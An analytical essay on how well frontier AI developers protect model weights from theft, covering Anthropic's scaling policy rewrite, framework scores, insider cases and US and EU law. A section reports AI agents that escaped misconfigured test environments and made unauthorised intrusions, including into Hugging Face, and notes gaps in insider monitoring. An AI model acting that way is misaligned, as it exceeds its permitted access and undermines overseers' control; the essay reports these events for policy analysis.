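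AI Lab Watch presumes that Anthropic made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard in time. The dates fit that explanation but don't prove it. A company might also realize that a promise is too broad only when it has to certify compliance.

Anthropic says it leaves out the strongest attackers because its tests should show that the model wouldn't add much to the harm they could already do. This makes sense for the main danger ASL-3 addresses, that people with modest resources could use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. A state with its own weapons scientists would learn little from such a model. But a state that wanted the model to catch up in AI or to break into other countries' computers would gain a great deal from it. ASL-3 may therefore be adequate against terrorists while offering no assurance about China.

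Anthropic has also been criticised over an attacker it does claim to stop. Its policy covers corporate espionage teams, and the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this must include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon. These companies rent out the kind of data centres in which developers run their models, so some of their staff can get physically close to the machines. The objection is based on the policy's wording, not on any known breach. Outsiders can't judge whether it is right, because Anthropic hasn't described in enough detail how it checks its cloud providers.

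### What the February 2026 rewrite changed

Anthropic's old policy also promised a future ASL-4 standard that would protect the weights from state-level attackers. AI Lab Watch doubted that Anthropic was on track to meet it by 2027 and expected companies to abandon such costly plans. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that no longer makes this promise unilaterally.

The July 2026 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against states is mostly in the second group. Anthropic recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" for models that can substitute for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. It also recommends controls on insiders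 strict enough to stop a company's chief executive from misusing a model.

Anthropic's plans for itself are more modest. It will keep or improve its ASL-3 protections and fund "moonshot" research into defences against the best-resourced attackers. It also plans to keep central records of all its critical AI development work and use AI to search them for security threats and for suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. Anthropic (2026) describes such goals as public targets against which it will grade itself, not "hard commitments". By April it had launched the moonshot projects and replaced that goal with more detailed ones.

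Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it harder to persuade others to act. Governments had moved slowly. The higher levels might also be impossible for one company to reach alone, and Anthropic cites RAND's judgement that SL5 was "currently not possible". The company could have kept the old structure by defining ASL-4 loosely enough to meet easily, but it thought this would defeat the purpose.

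Anthropic argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the world may be less safe, because the least careful companies would then set the pace. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that a company should try hard to do at least what it thinks everyone should have to do. For theft, Anthropic's argument is convincing only while a thief could take an equally good model from a rival. When Anthropic has the best model, its weights are the ones a state would most want, and weak security at its rivals doesn't make them less worth protecting.

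The policy does include commitments that apply if Anthropic can be confident that other developers are following the same recommendations. This is how a company would behave in an assurance game, but that confidence may be very hard to get. As AI Lab Watch notes, a company can't simply demonstrate its security level even if it wants to, so each will reasonably worry that the others are cutting corners.

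In the rewrite, Anthropic also says that it introduced ASL-3 on its own and that the burden on its operations was reasonable. If that is true, other leading developers can't easily argue that competition prevents them from reaching a similar level of security.

### What companies admit about themselves

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, describing how they tested it and what it can do. The cards cover the model's behaviour in much more detail than the building and network that hold its weights. Anthropic now also publishes Risk Reports, which are meant to cover its protections too. In the February 2026 report, the discussion of weight security under the main biological weapons threat is about a page long.

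The most informative passages are often the ones that embarrass the company. In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic admits that offline monitoring, meaning checks on records after the event, still doesn't cover all employees or all use of sensitive computer clusters. A dishonest employee would look for this sort of gap. The security blog rud.is (2026) singled out the admission because much of Anthropic's case for safety assumes that the monitoring is in place.

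The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another admission from that report. For 11 months, the filters meant to block help with biological weapons weren't running on the platforms where contractors rate the model's answers. About 50,000 people had access. Nobody stole anything, and outside vendors had vetted the contractors. But during that time Anthropic could have sincerely told a regulator that its filters were on and been wrong. A developer could be wrong in the same way when it says that two people must approve every access to the weights, which is a good reason to test controls instead of asking about them.

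A company that discloses its failures is more believable than one that discloses only successes, though it may also look worse than a rival that had the same failures and disclosed less about them. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results.

Outside reviewers could help judge developers' security, but so far they have looked at other matters. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examines one part of Anthropic's February report. METR had no complaint about how the company presented the evidence, but thought the argument overlooked a large speed-up in AI research before full automation. The review doesn't assess how well Anthropic protects its weights.

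According to rud.is, Anthropic's public model Fable 5 and its restricted model Mythos 5 have identical weights, but Fable 5 runs with more filters, which keep customers from using the model's strongest hacking abilities. A thief who copied the weights of Fable 5 would therefore have Mythos 5.

### Ratings and estimates

Stelling and colleagues, who work at the research group SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. A criterion scores 0% if the company doesn't mention it and 100% if it meets the highest standard. Firm commitments score higher than phrases such as "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three headings, another scored governance, and two more checked the results for consistency.

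| Developer | Overall | Risk treatment | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 5% | 16% |
| Median of all 12 | 18% | 21% | 20% |

The risk treatment score is the most relevant to theft, but it combines information security with measures against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The scores are low partly because the benchmark comes from industries with decades of practice. A company that copied the best provision for each criterion from among the 12 companies would score only 54%.

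These scores are for written frameworks, not for security itself. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company with strong security but a thin framework would score badly, and that one with strong promises but poor follow-through would score well. They rated the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which has since been rewritten, so Anthropic may no longer lead. The ranking also depends on the method. Meta narrowly beats Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which considers more than written frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Neither score is enough to conclude that one company's weights are safer than the other's.

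People with some inside knowledge can only estimate how secure the developers are. The scenario that includes Dean's *Security Forecast* put a fictional leading company at about SL2 in early 2026, working toward SL3. According to the Democrats on the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute said at a congressional hearing in April 2026 that the United States couldn't protect its model weights if the party chose to take them.

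These sources and the experts Brundage consulted suggest that the leading developers are between SL2 and SL3, well short of SL4, which fits what the companies claim. But the people making these estimates talk to one another and read the same reports, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A developer could also have improved a lot in 2026 without any of them knowing.

### What staff say

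The *Time* article that Mitch and colleagues relied on was about a report that the US State Department had commissioned from the consultancy Gladstone AI. Gladstone spoke with more than 200 people, including staff at frontier developers. Many of the technical staff privately thought their companies couldn't withstand a sustained campaign of theft by a sophisticated attacker.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a second Gladstone report, describes a former OpenAI researcher's account of security flaws, one of which had gone unfixed for months after staff reported it internally. OpenAI replied that the claims appeared outdated and didn't reflect its current practice. An outsider can't tell who is right, because Gladstone withheld the details to avoid helping attackers.

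Staff know things that no framework contains, such as whether people follow the rules when a deadline is close. But a researcher who sees careless habits in one team may not know what the security team monitors. Staff can also lose their jobs for sharing information with outsiders. The Romanian news agency Mediafax reports in *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, in a case that became public on 1 October 2026. OpenAI accuses them of passing on sensitive information, including to an outside review group, without following proper procedures, and says it doesn't dismiss people for raising concerns. The researchers say they acted within their duties.

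The case shows how security and outside scrutiny can conflict. A developer that takes theft seriously has to control what its staff share, and the same controls can keep a regulator from hearing about problems. Two other researchers, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, resigned within about a month. They criticised the companies' attitude to AI risk in general, which is little evidence of how well either company guards its weights.

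### The record of thefts and intrusions

The clearest case of theft from a frontier developer involves Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while building ties with companies in China. According to the indictment, he began in May 2022 and Google did not discover it until late 2023.

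Other cases are unproven or less serious. In 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of taking confidential files about its Grok models before a planned move to OpenAI. In October 2026 federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, who faces charges over a hidden recording device.

At least one outsider has also broken into a developer's systems. The *New York Times* reported in July 2024 that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging in early 2023 and taken details from employees' discussions of the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems that held the models. OpenAI told its staff in April 2023 but didn't tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government.

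Most of these cases involve people who already had legitimate access, which makes the insider exception in ASL-3 more worrying. All of them concern know-how, and none concerns the weights of a frontier model. Bengio and colleagues' finding that there was no publicly confirmed case of weight theft as of December 2025 is consistent with this record. (The leaks of Meta's and Mistral's models that RAND describes came from people who had received copies, not from break-ins at the developer.)

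#### Why the lack of reports proves little

How reassuring this is depends on the chance that the public would have heard about a theft. Let p be the probability, before looking at the record, that someone has stolen a frontier model's weights, and d the probability that such a theft would by now be public and confirmed. If there has been no report, the probability of a theft becomes

p × (1 − d) / (p × (1 − d) + 1 − p)

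Suppose we first put the chance that a theft has happened at 30%. If nine out of ten thefts became public, the lack of any public report would lower that chance to about 4%. If only two out of ten did, it would fall only to about 26%. These numbers are illustrative, but the record suggests that few thefts become public. OpenAI kept a known intrusion from the public for more than a year, and Google took about 19 months to notice theft by an employee who wasn't a professional spy. An intelligence service would be harder to catch and would have good reason to hide its use of the stolen copy. If American agencies learned of the theft, they might keep it secret to protect their sources.

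The lack of reported thefts is equally poor evidence that one has happened. Chinese companies distill the best American models on an industrial scale, and they would have less need to do so if they had the weights. This is a modest reason to doubt that a theft has happened. But an intelligence service might have stolen the weights and kept them from those companies, or found that the companies lacked the chips to use them well.

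### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress have asked the companies for the missing information. Axios' *Senators interrogate AI firms on China safeguards* (April 2026) reported that senators had sent nine questions to the heads of nine companies, including all five in the table, with answers due by 20 May. They asked how each company vets and monitors people with privileged access, and how many Chinese nationals have access to weights. According to the Office of Senator Banks (2026), they also asked whether the companies can stop Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they have policies for telling the government about threats they detect.

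Asking about nationality is a crude way to measure risk. The engineer arrested at OpenAI is a Saudi national, so a count of Chinese employees would not have included him. Asking how many people of any nationality can access the weights would reveal more.

On 30 September 2026 Ro Khanna, a Silicon Valley congressman and the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). He asked for data on every known attempt by China or another hostile actor to get illegal access to their model weights, and for a description of their defences. Alper reports in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, the French version of her Reuters story, that he warned China could wipe out the American lead with a single click. The companies did not immediately respond to her requests for comment.

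Asking about attempted thefts is more useful than asking about successful ones, because a company that detects many attempts, including skilled ones, probably has effective monitoring, while a company that reports none may not be looking. But Khanna belongs to the minority party in the House, so he can't compel anyone to answer. Even a full answer would cover only the attempts a company had noticed, and the companies could reasonably insist on giving the details in private.

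### The AI agents that left their test environments

In the summer of 2026 several developers disclosed that AI agents had got into other organisations' computers during testing. Anthropic reported three such incidents on 30 July and attributed them to an outside company's mistake in setting up the test environment. Meta disclosed a similar incident on 5 August, and Google has also reported such behaviour, according to Alper. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access in its own testing, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

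In most of these cases the agents didn't have to defeat a strong barrier. Anthropic and Meta were using test environments run by Irregular, the security company whose staff co-wrote *AI Security Priorities*. The Next Web reports that these environments were still connected to the public internet while the models' safeguards were deliberately off. Irregular described the incidents as misconfiguration, not escapes from a sandbox (an environment meant to confine a program). That seems fair for Anthropic's and Meta's cases, but it isn't very reassuring. A company that doesn't check whether its most dangerous tests are cut off from the internet may also have failed to check other barriers, and intruders often get in through this kind of mistake.

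The incidents also show how slowly a developer may notice a problem. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face break-in, the attack took place on 11–13 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face had disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The Next Web observes that no regulator caught any of the summer's incidents and that the public knows of them because the companies came forward. The known incidents would therefore exclude any embarrassing ones that a company found and kept quiet about.

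Anthropic treated the incidents as evidence about its own risk. In August it raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models pose in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

None of this shows that a state could steal the weights. The agents acted on outside systems by sending commands over the internet, and the weights stayed on the developers' machines. A spy would have to break in from outside, reach the systems that hold the weights and copy out terabytes of data unnoticed. The developers had also switched off safeguards for these tests and weren't relying on the test environments to protect the weights. A company could run its tests carelessly and still guard its weights well, or the reverse.

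The two problems overlap more as developers give agents more of their research to do. An agent that works inside the company's network, with permission to run jobs on the clusters that hold the weights, has much the same access as an employee. An outsider who took control of it, or a model that pursued its own goal, would already be past most of the defences against intrusion. Detecting the theft would then depend on the monitoring of sensitive clusters, which Anthropic acknowledges is still incomplete.

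## What the law already requires

Criminal law already punishes people who steal a developer's secrets, as Linwei Ding's conviction showed. Governments have done much less to make developers prevent the theft. By late 2026 the European Union, California, New York and Illinois had passed laws that cover the security of advanced models, while the US federal government had a plan, some advice and a voluntary accord. Most of these rules require a company to describe how it protects its weights and then follow that description. None of the American laws sets a level of protection, and the European law leaves room for dispute about what level it requires.

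### The European Union's "adequate" protection

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring that a developer actually be secure. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP (computer arithmetic operations), a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

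The Act doesn't define "adequate". The main guidance is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. Meta announced in 2025 that it would not sign. A company that doesn't sign must still meet Article 55 and show in some other way that its protection is adequate.

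Under the Code, each provider must set a "Security Goal", which according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals, means specifying which attackers its measures are meant to stop. These must include insiders. The provider must run background checks on employees and contractors who could get access to unreleased model weights, train staff to recognise insider threats, isolate models so that they can't copy themselves out, and check training data for tampering. It must also arrange regular security reviews by independent outsiders. Several of these measures resemble those RAND lists for SL2 and SL3.

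ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the appropriate security measures depend on the Security Goal the provider has specified. A provider whose goal is to stop criminals and ordinary insiders needs measures good enough to stop those groups. The provider itself initially decides whether its goal should also cover foreign intelligence services.

The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, could disagree and argue that protection for a model that can automate AI research is inadequate if it doesn't cover attacks by states. That would be a reasonable reading of the Act, and it is the best basis in existing law for requiring providers to keep China out. A provider would probably answer that no developer has reached SL4, so the Act can't already require it. Until a regulator or court settles what "adequate" means, neither companies nor the AI Office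 can be sure whether the Act requires more than SL3.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, is the model for the other two state laws. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, meaning companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 FLOP and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The FLOP count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Because starting to train such a model counts, the law applies before a company has released anything.

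Such a company has to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must describe the company's approach to ten topics. The seventh is protecting "unreleased model weights" against theft and tampering by insiders or outsiders. The law doesn't specify how capable an attacker the company must guard against, or how likely its practices must be to stop one.

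The law doesn't define "unreleased". It could mean weights that the developer hasn't published for download, which would include those of almost every closed model, or only the weights of models that aren't yet on sale. On the second reading, the duty would end on launch day, just when the developer starts sending copies to more data centres, and the release of Anthropic's public Fable 5 would also have ended the duty for its restricted Mythos 5, which has the same weights. The first reading makes more sense, since a model that customers can only query still has secret weights, but a company with a gap in its security could argue for the second.

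#### Which harms count

The framework covers catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evading the control of its developer or user.

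The law's definition of catastrophic risk fits a terrorist with a stolen model or an agent that runs out of control, but it fits a foreign state badly. If an intelligence service stole a model and its officers used it, under close supervision, to break into American power stations, the cyberattack part of the definition wouldn't apply, because humans would be overseeing the model. The definition also doesn't cover the loss of America's lead, the harm that members of Congress worry about most. A company could therefore plan its security around terrorists, much as Anthropic did with ASL-3, and still address every risk that the law defines as catastrophic.

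#### Changing the plan and hiding parts of it

SB 53 lets a company revise its framework whenever it likes, even to weaken it. If the change is material, the company must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Eight days before releasing Claude Opus 4 in 2025, Anthropic narrowed its security commitment by excluding more insiders from the attackers it promised to stop. Under SB 53 it could do the same today and publish its justification after the model was on sale.

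The company may also make any redactions needed to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity or national security. It has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full text for five years. Some secrecy is sensible, but redactions are easiest to justify for weight security, so readers will probably learn least about that topic.

#### Enforcement

Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish a proper framework, failing to follow it, and making materially false or misleading statements about it. The law excuses a false statement if the company made it in good faith and it was reasonable at the time. That exception would matter in a case like Anthropic's contractor platforms, where the filters were off for 11 months. If Anthropic had told the state the filters were on, the case would depend on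 whether it should have checked.

SB 53 requires no audit, so the attorney general would usually need an insider's help to find a violation. The law protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents when they report a breach of the law to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people within the company. An engineer in that position could report staff for skipping the two-person approval that the framework promised. The law doesn't list outside review groups as recipients, so an employee who went to one, as OpenAI accuses the researchers it dismissed of doing, would have less protection under it.

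### A theft that nobody has to report

All three state laws require developers to report "critical safety incidents", but define these so narrowly that most thefts of weights wouldn't count. Unauthorised access to the weights, or their exfiltration (copying them out), is an incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

An intelligence service that copied a frontier model and ran it quietly would probably cause no traceable injuries, so the developer could discover the theft and not have to report it to California under that heading. The duty to report would begin if the thief later used the model in an attack that killed people and someone connected the attack to the stolen copy. The developer would then have 15 days from discovery to report in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

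The part of California's SB 53 that protects employees has a wider definition, under which a theft also counts if it causes damage to property. But that definition mainly determines which employees the law protects, and it doesn't require the company to report anything.

Europe is stricter on this point. According to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP, developers have five days to tell the AI Office about a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the model has caused serious and irreversible disruption to critical infrastructure. A developer whose weights were stolen would therefore have to tell the AI Office, but might never have to tell California. This would be easy to fix, because each state's law already requires an agency to set up a way for companies to report incidents. A legislature would only need to delete the condition about death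 and injury. The change would also help with the problem Brundage raises, that nobody can penalise a company for a theft they never hear about.

### New York removes a duty to be secure

For a few months, New York had a stronger law on paper. The first version of the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, required a safety and security protocol that included "reasonable administrative, technical, and physical cybersecurity protections", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul had negotiated changes with the legislature, and she signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment repealed the original text, including the cybersecurity requirement.

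The current version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* applies from 1 January 2027 and repeats California's clause on unreleased weights word for word. It is slightly more demanding than California's law because the company must describe "in detail" how it handles the topic. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the final Act leaves out third-party audits and whistleblower protection, and sets lower fines than first proposed.

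The word "reasonable" would have let a court examine the protection itself, as well as whether the company had followed its plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that favours stricter regulation, made this argument before the amendment. It wrote in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that a duty to have reasonable protections would give the public recourse against companies that fail to protect it.

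It is less clear how much protection the word "reasonable" would have provided. Courts often judge what is reasonable partly by what similar companies do, and if the leading developers are between SL2 and SL3, SL3 might look reasonable. But courts don't always accept an industry's usual practice as good enough. In a 1932 case, *The T.J. Hooper*, an American appeals court held tugboat owners liable for not carrying working radios, although few tugs had them. A court might similarly find that every AI developer had neglected some cheap precaution. It would be much less likely to find a company unreasonable for lacking chips and buildings that nobody has yet.

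New York's enforcer has more options than California's. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the Act and may consider requiring companies to report or publish more, which could include fuller accounts of how they protect weights. The Act doesn't clearly let the office set a security level. Large developers must also file a statement of ownership, and privately held companies must list everyone with a stake of 5% or more. RAND's SL4 measures include vetting investors, and the state can at least learn from these statements who the investors are.

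The Act doesn't cover everyone who holds a copy of the weights. In *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), Davis Wright Tremaine explains that companies that only license or host other companies' models aren't frontier developers. A cloud provider that stores a developer's weights but trains no frontier model of its own therefore has no duties under the Act, even though its technicians may work next to the machines that hold those weights.

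### Audits

Illinois passed the first American law that requires large developers to hire an outside auditor. Akerman, a law firm, notes that neither California nor New York yet has a clear way to verify that a developer is following its own framework. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that the enacted Illinois law includes the clause on securing unreleased weights.

The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year from 1 January 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor gets unredacted versions of what the developer has published and anything else it reasonably needs, but the developer may require the auditor to read them on site and take no notes. The auditor then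 reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describes any material deviations.

This would catch some real failures, because an auditor can check whether the controls a company describes are actually running. That was the issue in both the contractor case and Anthropic's incomplete monitoring of its own staff. A company that expects an audit also has a reason to check its controls beforehand.

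But the auditor compares the company's practice only with the Act and the company's own framework. If the framework promises only to stop opportunists, a company that stops them passes. The Act requires the auditor to have experience with people who know about the safety of frontier models, but it doesn't mention experience in breaking into computer systems or require a mock attack. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency may ask to see the report, but the company can redact it for cybersecurity reasons, so the officials who enforce the law might not see the passage about weights.

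On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which regulate AI auditors. The laws don't require any developer to hire an auditor, although the CBS News headline, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, suggests they do. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, told CBS News that the industry couldn't simply "grade its own homework". According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with California law must register with the state from 2029, and may apply for a higher, government-approved status. A developer that chooses to be audited may find it easier to defend itself if someone later sues over harm.

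The rules on independence are fairly strict. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, so Irregular, which ran the test environments from which several agents reached the internet, couldn't audit those environments. A firm also may not assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit at that developer within the past 12 months. This rule is sensible, but it will make qualified auditors harder to find, because many of the people who understand how to protect a frontier model learned it at one of a handful of companies.

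Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an executive order that brought some of the deadlines forward by about a year. It also raised the possibility of placing approved auditors permanently inside frontier developers. That would suit security better than a yearly visit, because careless habits tend to return once the auditors leave. Other audit rules are still under discussion. Virginia has ordered a study, and two members of Congress have released a draft federal bill (DLA Piper, 2026).

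### The federal government

The federal government has no comparable law. *America's AI Action Plan*, which the White House published in July 2025, recommended that agencies work with leading developers to protect their AI from cyberattacks and insiders. It also called for technical standards for high-security AI data centres, mainly for military and intelligence use. These recommendations are for agencies, so a developer that ignored them would not break any rule.

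NIST is the natural author of a standard. It is part of the Commerce Department and includes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is the industry's main contact in government for testing models and works with developers through voluntary agreements. The draft SL5 standard builds on NIST's security catalogue, SP 800-53, which binds federal agencies but binds a private company only if a contract or another law requires it. The practices for AI agents that NIST published with the NSA and CISA in October 2026 are also voluntary.

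On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House. The accord has no legal force, but the Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) describes the meeting as an endorsement of self-regulation over government oversight. If developers are in an assurance game, the accord could still help, provided each company could see the others' audit results or trust whoever did.

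Federal law could also weaken state laws. SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency. If Congress replaced the state laws with a weaker national rule, California would no longer require developers to follow their published frameworks.

### The rules side by side

The table lists what each rule legally requires of a large developer. The European Union entries combine the Act with the Code, whose details apply to companies that have signed it.

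| Rule | Have a plan | Publish it | Meet a stated level of security | Independent audit | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Yes | A report goes to the AI Office | "Adequate", for attackers the provider specifies | Outside security reviews | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No | No | $1 million per violation |
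| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (framework and audits from 2028) | Yes | Yes, with redactions | No | Every year | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No | No | No | Optional | None for going without an audit |
| White House accord | No legal duty | No legal duty | No legal duty | Promised, not required | None |

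The fourth column matters most for defending against China, and it is nearly empty. A company with no defence against a state's routine operations would break no American rule, as long as it had never promised such a defence.

### Obeying the law and losing the weights

California law holds developers to the security frameworks they publish. Suppose one developer promises to stop criminals and does so. Another promises to stop routine operations by leading states, spends far more, and mostly succeeds, but one of its teams skips a control described in its framework for six months. Only the second developer has broken the law, even though it is much harder to steal from.

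Legislators who penalise companies for breaking their security promises, without setting a minimum, should expect more cautious promises. The legally safest framework for a company is one that promises little, or that describes ambitious measures as recommendations and goals. Google DeepMind already words its security levels that way, and Anthropic moved from firm commitments towards public targets in February 2026, a month after SB 53 took effect. Anthropic gave other reasons for its change, and there is no evidence that the law caused it.

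The fines would also do little to raise spending on security. In the worked example of the Gordon-Loeb model, a company that stood to lose $2 billion from a theft would spend about $123 million on security, while the best amount for society would be $816 million. If every theft also brought a $1 million fine, the best amount for the company would rise by only about $43,000. A European fine of 3% of annual revenue would do more. For a company with $40 billion in revenue, that is $1.2 billion, and if the fine were certain after a theft, the best amount for the company would rise to about $169 million, still far below the best amount for society.

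This may understate the American penalties. SB 53 caps the fine "per violation" but does not define how violations are counted, and an attorney general might treat a thousand unapproved accesses to the weights as a thousand violations. The fine could then reach $1 billion. A court might reject that count, and the attorney general would first have to learn about the accesses. A company may also fear the publicity of a lawsuit more than the fine.

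Requiring companies to describe their security gives staff a written promise to hold their employer to, and makes it risky for a company to claim protection it doesn't have. It also lets customers, investors and rivals compare what companies say they will do. Akerman likens the Illinois law to securities regulation, in which the state makes a company disclose and leaves the judgement to the public. That works tolerably well for investors, who can sell their shares if they dislike what they read. It works less well for a hospital that a thief attacks with a stolen model, because the hospital can't avoid the risk that way and the details it would most need are probably redacted.

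These laws would be more useful if they specified a security level. A developer in Illinois will already have to give an auditor its full framework and pay for a yearly check of whether it complies. If the Act required SL3, or SL4 above some capability, the same auditor could check for that level instead of whatever the company had chosen to promise, though the auditor would need staff who know how to break into secure systems.

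## Writing requirements for model weights

A legislature that wrote SL3 or SL4 into a statute would still have most of the drafting to do. RAND's levels describe what a system can withstand, so the legislature would also have to specify which files are covered, when a company's duties begin, and how to verify that it has met them. Careless drafting on any of these points can make the other requirements ineffective.

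### What the rule protects

A rule that covered only the final weights would leave other valuable copies of the model unprotected. During training, a developer regularly saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at that moment, so that a crash doesn't destroy weeks of work. A checkpoint from the last days of training may be nearly as good as the final model. Engineers also make compressed copies that cost less to run, and adapted copies for particular products. A safer rule would cover any set of learned values that someone could use to run the model or cheaply recover most of its abilities, along with the keys that decrypt those values.

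It is harder to decide whether the law should also cover training code and other know-how. The draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues covers research and software that could help an adversary build a comparable model. It also covers the model's inputs, which an attacker could poison, and its outputs, which a rival could distill. That scope is reasonable for a company that has chosen SL5, but it would be a heavy duty to impose by statute because know-how doesn't stay in one place.

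As Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out, keeping weights off laptops removes whole categories of attack, but a developer can't do the same with an idea its researchers need every day. Code, documents and memories also need different defences. Their report adds six attacks to RAND's earlier list that matter mainly for insights, such as looking over someone's shoulder, drawing an employee into conversation and learning secrets from former staff. The 20 experts who advised on the report thought even amateurs could manage some of the attacks, because they depend on the defender's mistakes. Even the most valuable ideas can be easy to steal. Workshop participants said the attention mechanism, the central idea in the design of most modern language models, was compact enough to leak through an overheard phone call.

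The report defines five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, to defend against the same five classes of attacker. Each level includes the measures in the weight security level of the same number and adds others. In the table below, a compartment is a group whose members may share a particular secret only with one another.

| Level | Main measures it adds for insights | Effect on daily work |
|---|---|---|
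| ISL1 | Private AI systems for internal tests, intrusion detection on key machines | Very small |
| ISL2 | Encrypted devices, sharing only with teams that need to know, exit procedures for departing staff | Small |
| ISL3 | Formal sensitivity labels, named compartments, no personal devices or removable drives, software that flags unusual behaviour by staff | Noticeable |
| ISL4 | Air-gapped networks, no AI coding assistants that run elsewhere, remote work only from approved places, strict rules on foreign travel | Changes how the company operates |
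| ISL5 | No remote work, living quarters on site, nobody in more than one of the top compartments | Severe |

There is a good case for protecting insights against theft by China in particular. A stolen model loses its value as better ones appear, but a stolen training method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on people's ratings of its answers. A thief who had learned this method before it was published wouldn't have gained a working model, but could have made all its later ones much more useful. Exploiting such a method takes chips, data and engineers, and China has enough of all three to benefit. But some insights stay secret for only weeks before someone else finds them, and people disagree about whether society gains or loses when general improvements spread. The experts mostly agreed on the cost of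 the higher levels, but not on whether the protection was worth it.

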